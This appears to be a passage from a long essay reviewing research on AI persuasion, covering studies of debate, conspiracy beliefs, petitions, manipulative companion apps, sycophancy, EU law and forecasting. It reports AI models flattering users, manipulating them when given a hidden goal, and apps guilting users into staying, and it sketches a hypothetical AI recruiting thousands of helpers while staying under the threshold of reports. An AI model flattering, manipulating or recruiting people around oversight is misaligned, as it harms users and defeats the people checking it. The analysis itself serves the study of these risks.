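*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a persuader needs a causal model. In its game, a persuader wants a target to choose a particular policy out of three. Each policy affects three things the target may like or dislike, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development. The target knows only five of the nine effects. If the target learns two particular effects out of the missing four, the persuader's policy becomes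 the most attractive, but if the target learns all four, a different policy does. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and wants, and then decide what to leave out.

The AI persuader was o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully and responded only to relevant facts. In the second, people played the same role as the program.

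| Target | Does the persuader see what the target knows and wants? | o3's success | People's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes | 65% | 22% |
| Program | No, the persuader has to ask | 6% | 29% |
| Person | No, the persuader has to ask | 51% | 34% |

When o3 had to ask, it did no better against the program than a persuader who revealed facts at random. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. This hardly mattered against human targets. People may volunteer what they want, and they respond to rhetoric that the program ignored. o3's lead over human persuaders in the last row comes from only 87 conversations and could be partly due to chance, but o3 also outperformed them in a third experiment, which measured changes in people's real opinions.

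These results show that a system can persuade people without working out much about the person it is talking to. They don't show that language models lack causal models of people, because o3 may have failed only because it was bad at planning over several steps. Newer models might do better.

### Evidence against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking to an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. The AI summarised the belief in a statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI then argued against the belief, and the participant rated the statement again. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, whereas corrections of conspiracy theories usually have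 modest effects. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little to change such beliefs, because they serve psychological needs.

The conversation might have worked because of its facts, its friendly tone, its length or the AI's reputation for neutrality. To find out, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants:

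| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the original. Without evidence, the AI relied much more on stories and somewhat more on appeals to empathy, and its effect was about a third as large. The experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about six points, so tone and framing could still have modest effects.

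People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even among those whose trust was well below average, belief fell by nearly 11 points more than in a control group. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's belief reduced that belief about 79% as much as a full conversation did.

Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the original version, average belief fell from about 80 to 70, and roughly one in six participants went from thinking the theory was true to thinking it was false.

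Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can persuade people of claims the evidence doesn't support. They instructed a model to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The model could promote conspiracy theories effectively, and the researchers concluded that people are not inherently less susceptible to AI that misleads them. However, arguments against the theories produced more large changes of mind, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguments in favour.

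### Personal details, larger models and more claims

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether knowing a person's age, income, politics and similar details helps an AI persuade them. In the study, 820 people debated online, some against GPT-4 and others against another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more with it were 82% higher than in debates between people. An increase of that size would turn an even chance into about 65%. Without the information, the increase was 21%, which could easily have been chance. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the true figure for the first could be anywhere from about 26% to 161%.

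Much larger experiments found that personal information made little difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, covering 19 models and 707 political issues, in which 76,977 British adults talked with an AI model. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Giving the model information about the participant, or training it on such information, added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

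The two studies used different measures and formats, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that differences in context explain much of the disagreement between studies of AI persuasion. But the larger study gives a far more precise estimate, and it suggests that the potential to tailor propaganda to each voter should not be the main reason to fear AI.

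Larger models were more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to persuade, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, where the big AI companies' safeguards don't apply.

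The number of factual claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Models that concentrated on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Appealing to the participant's moral values worked less well than this general instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about someone's experiences and listens sympathetically.

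Across all the experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it concentrated on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by about 16 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Making false claims didn't seem to help, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce many claims quickly runs out of true ones.

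### AI against expert persuaders

To say that AI persuasion is superhuman, researchers have to compare it with people who are good at persuading and have a reason to try. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who could earn money by persuading well. Part of the models' advantage came from emphatic words that express certainty. However, the human persuaders were ordinary online workers.

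Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other human persuaders included the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

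| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, reviewed their old conversations and saw what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each person was in the first two studies, and none of the estimates exceeded the AI's average.

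The AI's advantage was mostly speed. It replied with an average of 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like an advantage in speed than in quality. The advantage might shrink in a shop, where a salesperson speaking at an ordinary pace could say 294 words in about two minutes.

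Participants were bad at noticing when the AI or a human persuader got facts wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Altman's forecast has therefore come true for text conversations between strangers. These models out-persuaded every group of experts they faced, although they probably don't qualify as AGI. They may not out-persuade friends, whom people already trust, or experienced salespeople and negotiators, whom the researchers did not test.

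An AI's influence also depends on getting people to talk to it. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would give a stranger's chatbot that long. Platforms that require users to verify their identity may also prevent a persuasive AI from reaching its targets. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages usually differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so a mediocre argument seen by millions can have more influence than a brilliant one that few people read.

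The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Changing people's opinions permanently would probably require talking to them repeatedly.

### From opinions to actions

People don't always act on what they agree with, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. After talking to an AI or a professional canvasser, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance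 to donate, and neither effect was detectable.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with an AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

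In both experiments, a conversation's effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signatures. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though they still added 16 points. Most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who didn't. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons doesn't need more facts about them to sign a petition, but may need a reason to sign it now.

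### Does emotion do the work?

Emotional appeals don't change opinions more than facts do, which suggests that an AI doesn't change opinions mainly by reading and exploiting feelings. The conversations about conspiracy theories lost most of their effect when the evidence was removed. Instructing a model to listen sympathetically worked less well than simply instructing it to persuade. Human persuaders did no better when they relied on stories, shared values or open questions than when they relied on facts.

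The answer is less clear for actions. All eight strategies for getting signatures worked, including the one that aimed to arouse emotion. The best, which combined all the others, added 23.7 points, only 7.5 more than the worst. Emotion may be one of several ways to prompt people to act, with no special power.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined manipulative tactics directly in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards instead. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear. In another, they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

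In the conversations about public policy, 30% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, and about 9% did when it was given only the goal. The second figure is evidence about propensity, because it shows that a model with a goal sometimes manipulates people without being told to.

The extra manipulation had little effect. In conversations about public policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to act. The manipulative version did better on one measure of belief in conversations about investments, and on a different measure in conversations about supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while disparaging other groups and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations,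 and the model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

Emotion may also affect how people judge an argument. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), an AI added emotional language to fallacious arguments, such as the claim that vaccines are useless because flu vaccines sometimes fail. The paper concluded that this made people worse at detecting the fallacies. An emotional appeal could therefore help a bad argument even if the appeal persuades few people by itself.

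### Saying goodbye to a companion

Emotion seems to matter more for keeping people in a conversation. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer users an artificial friend or partner, and most earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly and then announcing that it was leaving, 200 times per app. Five of the apps used manipulative replies to keep the user from leaving, on average in 37% of cases. Some replies suggested that leaving would hurt the companion, and others hinted that the user would miss something. The sixth, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this.

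The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people, who talked to a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye:

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
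| It demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It pretends to hold the user back physically | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All the manipulative replies worked. Participants' ratings of their feelings suggested that the hint of one more thing to say worked through curiosity and that anger led people to answer the other replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. Many people replied out of politeness, and about three-quarters of those who kept writing said again that they wanted to leave. Guilt might affect someone who has talked to the same companion every day for a year more strongly, because 15 minutes is hardly long enough to feel responsible for anyone. The hint worked just as well after five minutes as after 15, so curiosity didn't depend on a long relationship.

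In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read and judged these replies. The pleading and the pretended restraint made them more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The hint that the app had more to say had no such effect, although people recognised it as manipulative. This hint was the most effective tactic and also one of the least resented, which gives companies a reason to use it.

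An extra minute and a half of conversation is a small effect. But an AI that can keep people talking has more time to present facts, and if they come back, it can repeat those facts before their influence fades. Using emotion to keep people engaged could therefore support factual persuasion, even if it changes no opinions by itself.

### Flattery and attachment

Flattery also brings people back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in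 51% of cases on average.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. On a seven-point scale, those who used the flattering model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The flattering model's replies also included less about the other person's point of view.

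People rated the flattering model's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Since developers train models partly on users' ratings, they may unintentionally make them more flattering. Millions of people could then become slightly more stubborn in their quarrels without anyone trying to persuade them, which fits Altman's worry about accidental persuasion.

The evidence on emotional reliance is weaker. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT that compared text with voice chatbots and personal with impersonal conversations, and measured loneliness and emotional dependence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises a related exploratory study, in which people who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more.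 These differences were small. The study had no control group without a chatbot, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so it doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone lonelier.

Believing that a chatbot has feelings may strengthen a user's attachment to it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research on Replika in which emotionally dependent users often saw their companion as having needs that they had to meet. A plea not to leave would presumably affect these users more than it would affect participants who had met the companion 15 minutes earlier.

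### Where European law draws the line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". Akbulut and colleagues point out this limit and argue that developers should also test for manipulation below this threshold, partly because small harms to many individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

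The harm requirement keeps the law from banning ordinary advertising, but it makes the companion apps hard to classify. Keeping someone in a chat for another minute is not significant harm, though doing it every night to a lonely teenager might be. A regulator would have to show that the app caused the harm, which is difficult when research on reliance can't yet separate cause from effect. Factual persuasion raises a different problem, because an AI that makes 37 claims in a conversation, several of them false, may mislead someone more than a clumsy appeal to guilt would, yet it might not be using a manipulative technique if nobody intended the errors.

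The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A regulator enforcing this ban does not have to prove that anyone used the information to manipulate. The ban protects people who can't easily leave, such as an employee whose boss monitors her mood. In the washing-machine shop, it would generally stop the owner from using AI to track whether the salesperson was bored, but not to detect that a customer was anxious. If the owner used that information to frighten the customer into buying a warranty she didn't need, the case would fall under the rule on manipulation, and she would probably struggle to show that the price of a warranty was a significant harm.

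## How far superhuman influence could go

Current models already out-persuade expert humans in short text conversations, but that doesn't show how much more persuasive a superintelligence could be. It would gain little if persuasion is like noughts and crosses, which the best humans already play almost perfectly, but it could gain a great deal if persuasion is like chess, where programs easily beat the best players alive.

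### Bigger models, slightly better messages

The clearest sign of a plateau comes from single written messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages on 25,982 people. The messages covered ten American political issues and were written by 24 models of very different sizes. The leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

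Persuasiveness grew with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same amount. Growing a model from 1 billion adjustable connections to 10 billion helps about as much as growing it from 10 billion to 100 billion, although the second step is far more expensive. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model does both reliably, extra size has little left to improve. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, also finds diminishing returns to size.

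Under a logarithmic law, persuasion would still keep rising as compute grows. In the large British experiments on AI conversations, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points of persuasion on a 100-point scale. If training compute grew tenfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective compute overall, five more years would add about 8 points. That gain would be substantial, but most people's opinions would still be closer to where they started than to the opposite view.

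These results come from strangers who read or exchanged a few hundred words, usually once. A superintelligence might talk to the same person for years, which none of the experiments tested. A rough calculation suggests that repeated conversations could matter. In the contest with elite debaters, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. If the effect faded at a steady rate for seven and a half months, about 77% of it remained from each month to the next. At that rate, an AI that talked to someone monthly and added another 12.9 points each time would eventually shift that person's opinion by about 57 points. That estimate is too high because the AI would use up its best arguments. If later conversations added only a third as much, the shift would level off at about 19 points, ten times what remained after one conversation.

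Tailoring a message to one person might also make it more persuasive than the experiments suggest. Models that were told someone's age and politics were only slightly more persuasive, but a gambling debt or a feud with a manager reveals much more about what that person might be talked into.

An AI agent that can act could also influence people without relying on argument. It could pay them for work that looks ordinary, do them favours, or get a colleague to vouch for it. Someone who accepts £50 to collect a parcel doesn't need to change any opinions first. Studies of political messages don't measure these methods, so the plateau they found applies to argument, not to influence in general.

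### Wary listeners

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and they consider the speaker's competence and possible motives for misleading them. He reasons that people evolved to be good at filtering what they hear, because otherwise listening would usually have harmed our ancestors, they would have stopped doing it, and communication would not have survived. He also points out that propaganda and advertising campaigns usually change far fewer minds than their reputation suggests.

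The AI experiments partly support him. Facts worked better than emotional appeals, and most people who believed a conspiracy theory still believed it after talking with the AI. But telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference, and people were very bad at noticing false claims. Wariness seems to protect people less when they can't easily check what they hear and the speaker has no obvious stake in the outcome.

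People could also become warier as persuaders improve. Suppose the customer in the washing-machine shop knows that an AI sales agent can make any warranty sound like a bargain. Good and bad warranties would then sound equally good, so by Bayes' rule the pitch should not change her estimate of whether this one is worth buying. To persuade her, the agent would have to offer evidence she could check herself. Her wariness protects her only if she knows she is dealing with such an agent, and a system could hide its identity or work through someone she trusts.

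### A prediction that can be tested

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think there are few real-world tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. In many others, they argue, much of the error can't be eliminated because the outcome is partly random. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best strategy is to guess heads every time and be right 60% of the time, so a person who has noticed the bias will do as well as a superintelligence.

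Narayanan and Kapoor believe that skilled humans are already near the limit of how well forecasting and persuasion can be done. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people worked in teams with the help of simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

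The forecasting half is easier to test. As Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains, an AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude, plus a program that guides it through a long process of research. Metaculus, the forecasting website, has repeatedly compared a team of these bots with a team of professional human forecasters. The questions concern events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have read the answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores, where a negative number means that the professionals won:

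| Season | Bot team's score against professionals, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

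AI did better in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, which an AI won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written while the contest was under way, compared such tournaments to exhibition matches and did not think they could show that AI equals human forecasters. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he had little reason to play down AI's success. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, but founders whose AI lost money would have been less likely to mention it.

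A tie doesn't refute the prediction that AI would not *meaningfully* outperform trained people. We would expect a tie if both sides had reached the limit of what anyone can foresee, but we would also expect one briefly if AI were overtaking people. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by summer. If they stay level with the professionals for several more seasons while the underlying models improve, irreducible error will be a good explanation. De Neufville doubts that the bots are near their ceiling, partly because some of their flaws look easy to fix, such as their inability to read certain web pages that people can read.

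The way the bots caught up is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas. De Neufville says a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and he describes an agent that worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. He thinks human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. Some error that looked irreducible may therefore have come from a lack of time. AI's advantage over expert debaters was also mostly speed.

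### From forecasting people to steering them

To steer someone, a persuader has to predict what that person will do if told a particular thing. Forecasters call this a conditional forecast. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he consulted thought that AI still trailed the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

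Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify a cause. Suppose salespeople tell the story about a neighbour's ruined floorboards only to customers who already look anxious. Customers who hear the story will buy more warranties than those who don't, even if the story has no effect. An AI that served thousands of customers could test whether the story works by telling it to a random half of them. It couldn't run that experiment on a particular government official, because there is only one of her and she would remember the first attempt.

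The other half of the prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interests, remains largely untested. AI has persuaded people to sign petitions and to give away part of a £1 bonus, but these are small sacrifices that many people make gladly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to earlier tests, in which participants risked only small sums, such as a £20 bonus. Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into ruining themselves. Informal role-played tests, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into something they have resolved not to do, are too few and too poorly documented to settle the question.

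Fraudsters sometimes persuade people to hand over their savings, so people can be persuaded to act against their own interests. It is much less clear whether an AI would succeed far more often than a practised swindler. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they are unsure how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience. Those limitations could be decisive in fraud, because an AI that could pursue every lead for years might outdo the swindler without making better arguments.

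### Why human performance may be a poor guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that there is nothing special about the human level as a limit on what a mind can do. Human brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on the food our ancestors could find, and evolution never selected for the best possible persuader. Genewein and colleagues also think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if we count what many AI systems could do together.

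Chess supports this view. For centuries the strongest play was human, and it turned out to be well below what was possible. But a chess program can see the whole board, knows the rules exactly, and can practise against itself millions of times. A system trying to persuade someone can't see what she is thinking and has no exact copy of her to practise on. It could practise on simulated people, but it would then learn what persuades the simulations, which might respond differently from her.

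AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor more directly. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that calculations about what it can't do will be moot. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI will lack skill, but a weaker one to the argument from irreducible error, because self-improvement doesn't help with guessing a coin toss. Still, nobody knows how much of human behaviour is that random, and our own failure to predict someone doesn't prove that she is unpredictable.

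The argument shows that we can't infer the upper limit of an ability from human performance, but not that the limit is high. For persuasion, the evidence so far is compatible with either a high or a low limit.

### Ten million people or one official

A system could have great influence even if it were not very persuasive. Suppose an AI asks people to help it with something they should refuse, and one in a thousand agrees. If it asks ten million people, it can expect 10,000 helpers, but if it needs the help of one particular official, it has only a 0.1% chance of success.

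Many plans fall between these extremes, because several people could each do the job. If n people could, and each has a 0.1% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| People who could each do the job | Chance that at least one agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A bank where any of 5,000 employees can approve a large transfer would therefore be very vulnerable. Requiring two employees to approve each transfer would help a lot. The AI's chance of persuading both members of any particular pair would be one in a million, provided it couldn't use the first to win over the second.

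Software can reach ten million people much more easily than a person can. A typical conversation in the contest with debaters lasted 14 minutes. Ten million conversations of that length would take about 2.3 million hours, or more than 1,100 years of full-time work for one person. An AI that could hold 100,000 conversations at once would finish in about a day, if ten million people were willing to talk to it.

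The figure of 10,000 helpers assumes that everyone has the same chance of agreeing and decides independently. But people read the same news and warn each other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the public learns of the scheme at the start and nobody helps, and that otherwise one person in 500 agrees. The average is still 10,000 helpers, but the AI would get either none or about 20,000. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so their attempts would tend to succeed or fail together.

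Detection matters even more. If one person in a hundred reports the approach to the authorities, ten million approaches would produce about 100,000 reports, and the AI would get its 10,000 helpers only if nobody acted on any of those reports. The number of helpers it can expect before the first report is p / r, where p is the chance that a person helps and r is the chance that a person reports it. Here that is 0.1% divided by 1%, or a tenth of a helper. If the authorities acted only after a thousand reports, the AI could expect about 100 helpers.

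An AI could improve these odds by asking for things that don't seem worth reporting, such as collecting a parcel or opening an account. But the people who agree may not be the ones it needs. If one person in a thousand has access to an important computer system, and those people are as easy to persuade as anyone else, only about ten of the 10,000 helpers would have that access.

The same arithmetic overstates the chance that repeated attempts on the official would succeed. About 700 independent attempts would give an even chance of success, but attempts on one person are not independent. She would probably block the sender after the second or third.

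### Limits of skill and limits of information

A superintelligence could presumably raise the rate of one in a thousand, but by how much depends on why people refuse. More skill would help with people who refuse because the persuader put its case badly, but others refuse for reasons the persuader has no way to know about.

Suppose the official would listen to a complaint about her employer if she had just been passed over for promotion, and would otherwise report it to security. The AI can't find out whether she was passed over, and puts the chance at 10%. However well it words the complaint, this approach will work at most 10% of the time. If it could read her email, it would know whether to try. The improvement would come entirely from information, and a much less intelligent system that could read the same email could make the same choice.

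Genewein and colleagues list several limits that would apply to any ASI, so they say it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The speed of light and the energy needed for computation will rarely limit persuasion. Incomplete knowledge and imprecise observation matter much more, because they limit how well anything can be predicted or controlled. Time matters too, because a system that can't simulate a society accurately enough has to try things in the real world and wait for the results. A superintelligence could start a million friendships at once, but it would still take years for any of them to become an old friendship.

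A cleverer system would also be better at getting information. It might ask the official a revealing question, buy records from a data broker, or break into her phone. Genewein and colleagues also caution that these general limits don't easily show whether an ASI could do any particular thing, so nobody can use them to calculate a maximum success rate for persuasion. But people can affect how much information the system and its target have. The official's employer can keep its promotion decisions confidential, and she can phone a colleague on a number she already has before she acts on an unusual request.

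## How explainers, companies and governments use the word

None of the research definitions of superintelligence requires feelings, but several popular explanations do. These explanations seem to combine two ways of classifying AI that measure different things.

### Four types and three levels

In November 2016 The Conversation published *Understanding the Four Types of AI* by Arend Hintze, a researcher at Michigan State University. Hintze sorted machines by what they can represent:

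- A reactive machine responds only to the situation in front of it. Deep Blue looked at the position on the chessboard and chose a move, almost without regard to what had happened before.
- A machine with limited memory also uses the recent past. A self-driving car, for example, has to watch other cars for a while to know their speed and direction.
- A machine with theory of mind would understand that people have thoughts and emotions that affect what they do.
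- A self-aware machine would also represent itself, which Hintze equated with being conscious.

Hintze thought only reactive and limited-memory machines existed in 2016. His types don't measure skill. He put AlphaGo, which had beaten one of the world's best Go players that spring, in the lowest type alongside Deep Blue, while a self-aware machine might be bad at Go.

He did connect self-awareness with reading emotion. When someone honks behind us in traffic, he wrote, we assume the driver is angry or impatient because that is how we feel when we honk. This is simulation theory again, and if the theory is right, a self-aware machine would have an advantage in reading our emotions. But a machine without self-awareness could also infer the driver's impatience from information about traffic.

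The progression from narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence ranks systems by skill. Business-school professors Andreas Kaplan and Michael Haenlein used it in *Siri, Siri, in My Hand* (2019), along with a separate typology based on kinds of competence. In that typology, "analytical" AI has cognitive intelligence, "human-inspired" AI adds emotional intelligence, and "humanized" AI adds social intelligence and would be self-aware.

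Kaplan and Haenlein's description of ASI draws on both the ladder and the typology, which they had presented separately. They expected such systems to be "self-aware and conscious" and to have scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. Those three abilities are the examples in Bostrom's 1998 definition. Bostrom had left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, but Kaplan and Haenlein said in passing that it would be.

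Their own illustrations, which imagine three versions of Apple's assistant Siri, don't require any version to feel anything. The narrow version recognises your voice but can't drive your car. The general version could also make coffee and write. The superintelligent version could solve hard mathematical problems instantly or produce a bestseller in moments.

Also in 2019, Naveen Joshi's Forbes article *7 Types of Artificial Intelligence* combined Hintze's four types and the three levels of the ladder in one list. Joshi matched narrow AI with the reactive and limited-memory types. A reader could easily assume that the remaining two types and two levels also match, so that general AI has theory of mind and superintelligence is self-aware.

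### What the explainers say

IBM made this match in *Understanding the Different Types of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), placing theory of mind under general AI and self-awareness under "super AI". It wrote that super AI would go beyond understanding human experience to "feel emotions, have needs and possess beliefs and desires" of its own.

This treats feeling as a more advanced form of understanding, but feeling is separate from understanding and no more advanced. A dog probably feels fear and affection without being superintelligent, and a salesperson can get better at understanding customers' worries without starting to share them.

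Matching theory of mind with general AI has also become harder to defend. If theory of mind belonged to general AI, a system that passed tests of it would suggest that AGI had arrived. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on standard false-belief questions, yet hardly anyone concluded that it was an AGI. IBM also gave emotion-recognition software as an example of theory of mind under development, but software that detects anxiety in a customer's voice may not detect that she holds a false belief about her guarantee.

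Another IBM explainer, *What Is Artificial Superintelligence?*, gives a definition much closer to the research ones. It describes a hypothetical system with "an intellectual scope beyond human intelligence" and, unlike the other IBM page, doesn't make feelings part of the definition.

TechTarget, a publisher of technology guides, defines ASI as a system with "intellectual powers beyond those of humans" across a comprehensive range of fields. This definition covers the domains well but is weaker on how far the system must surpass humans, because it uses "beyond" where Good and Bostrom used "far" and "greatly". A system slightly better than people at everything would qualify. The definition also doesn't specify which humans the system has to beat, though it is no vaguer on this point than Bostrom's short definition of 2014.

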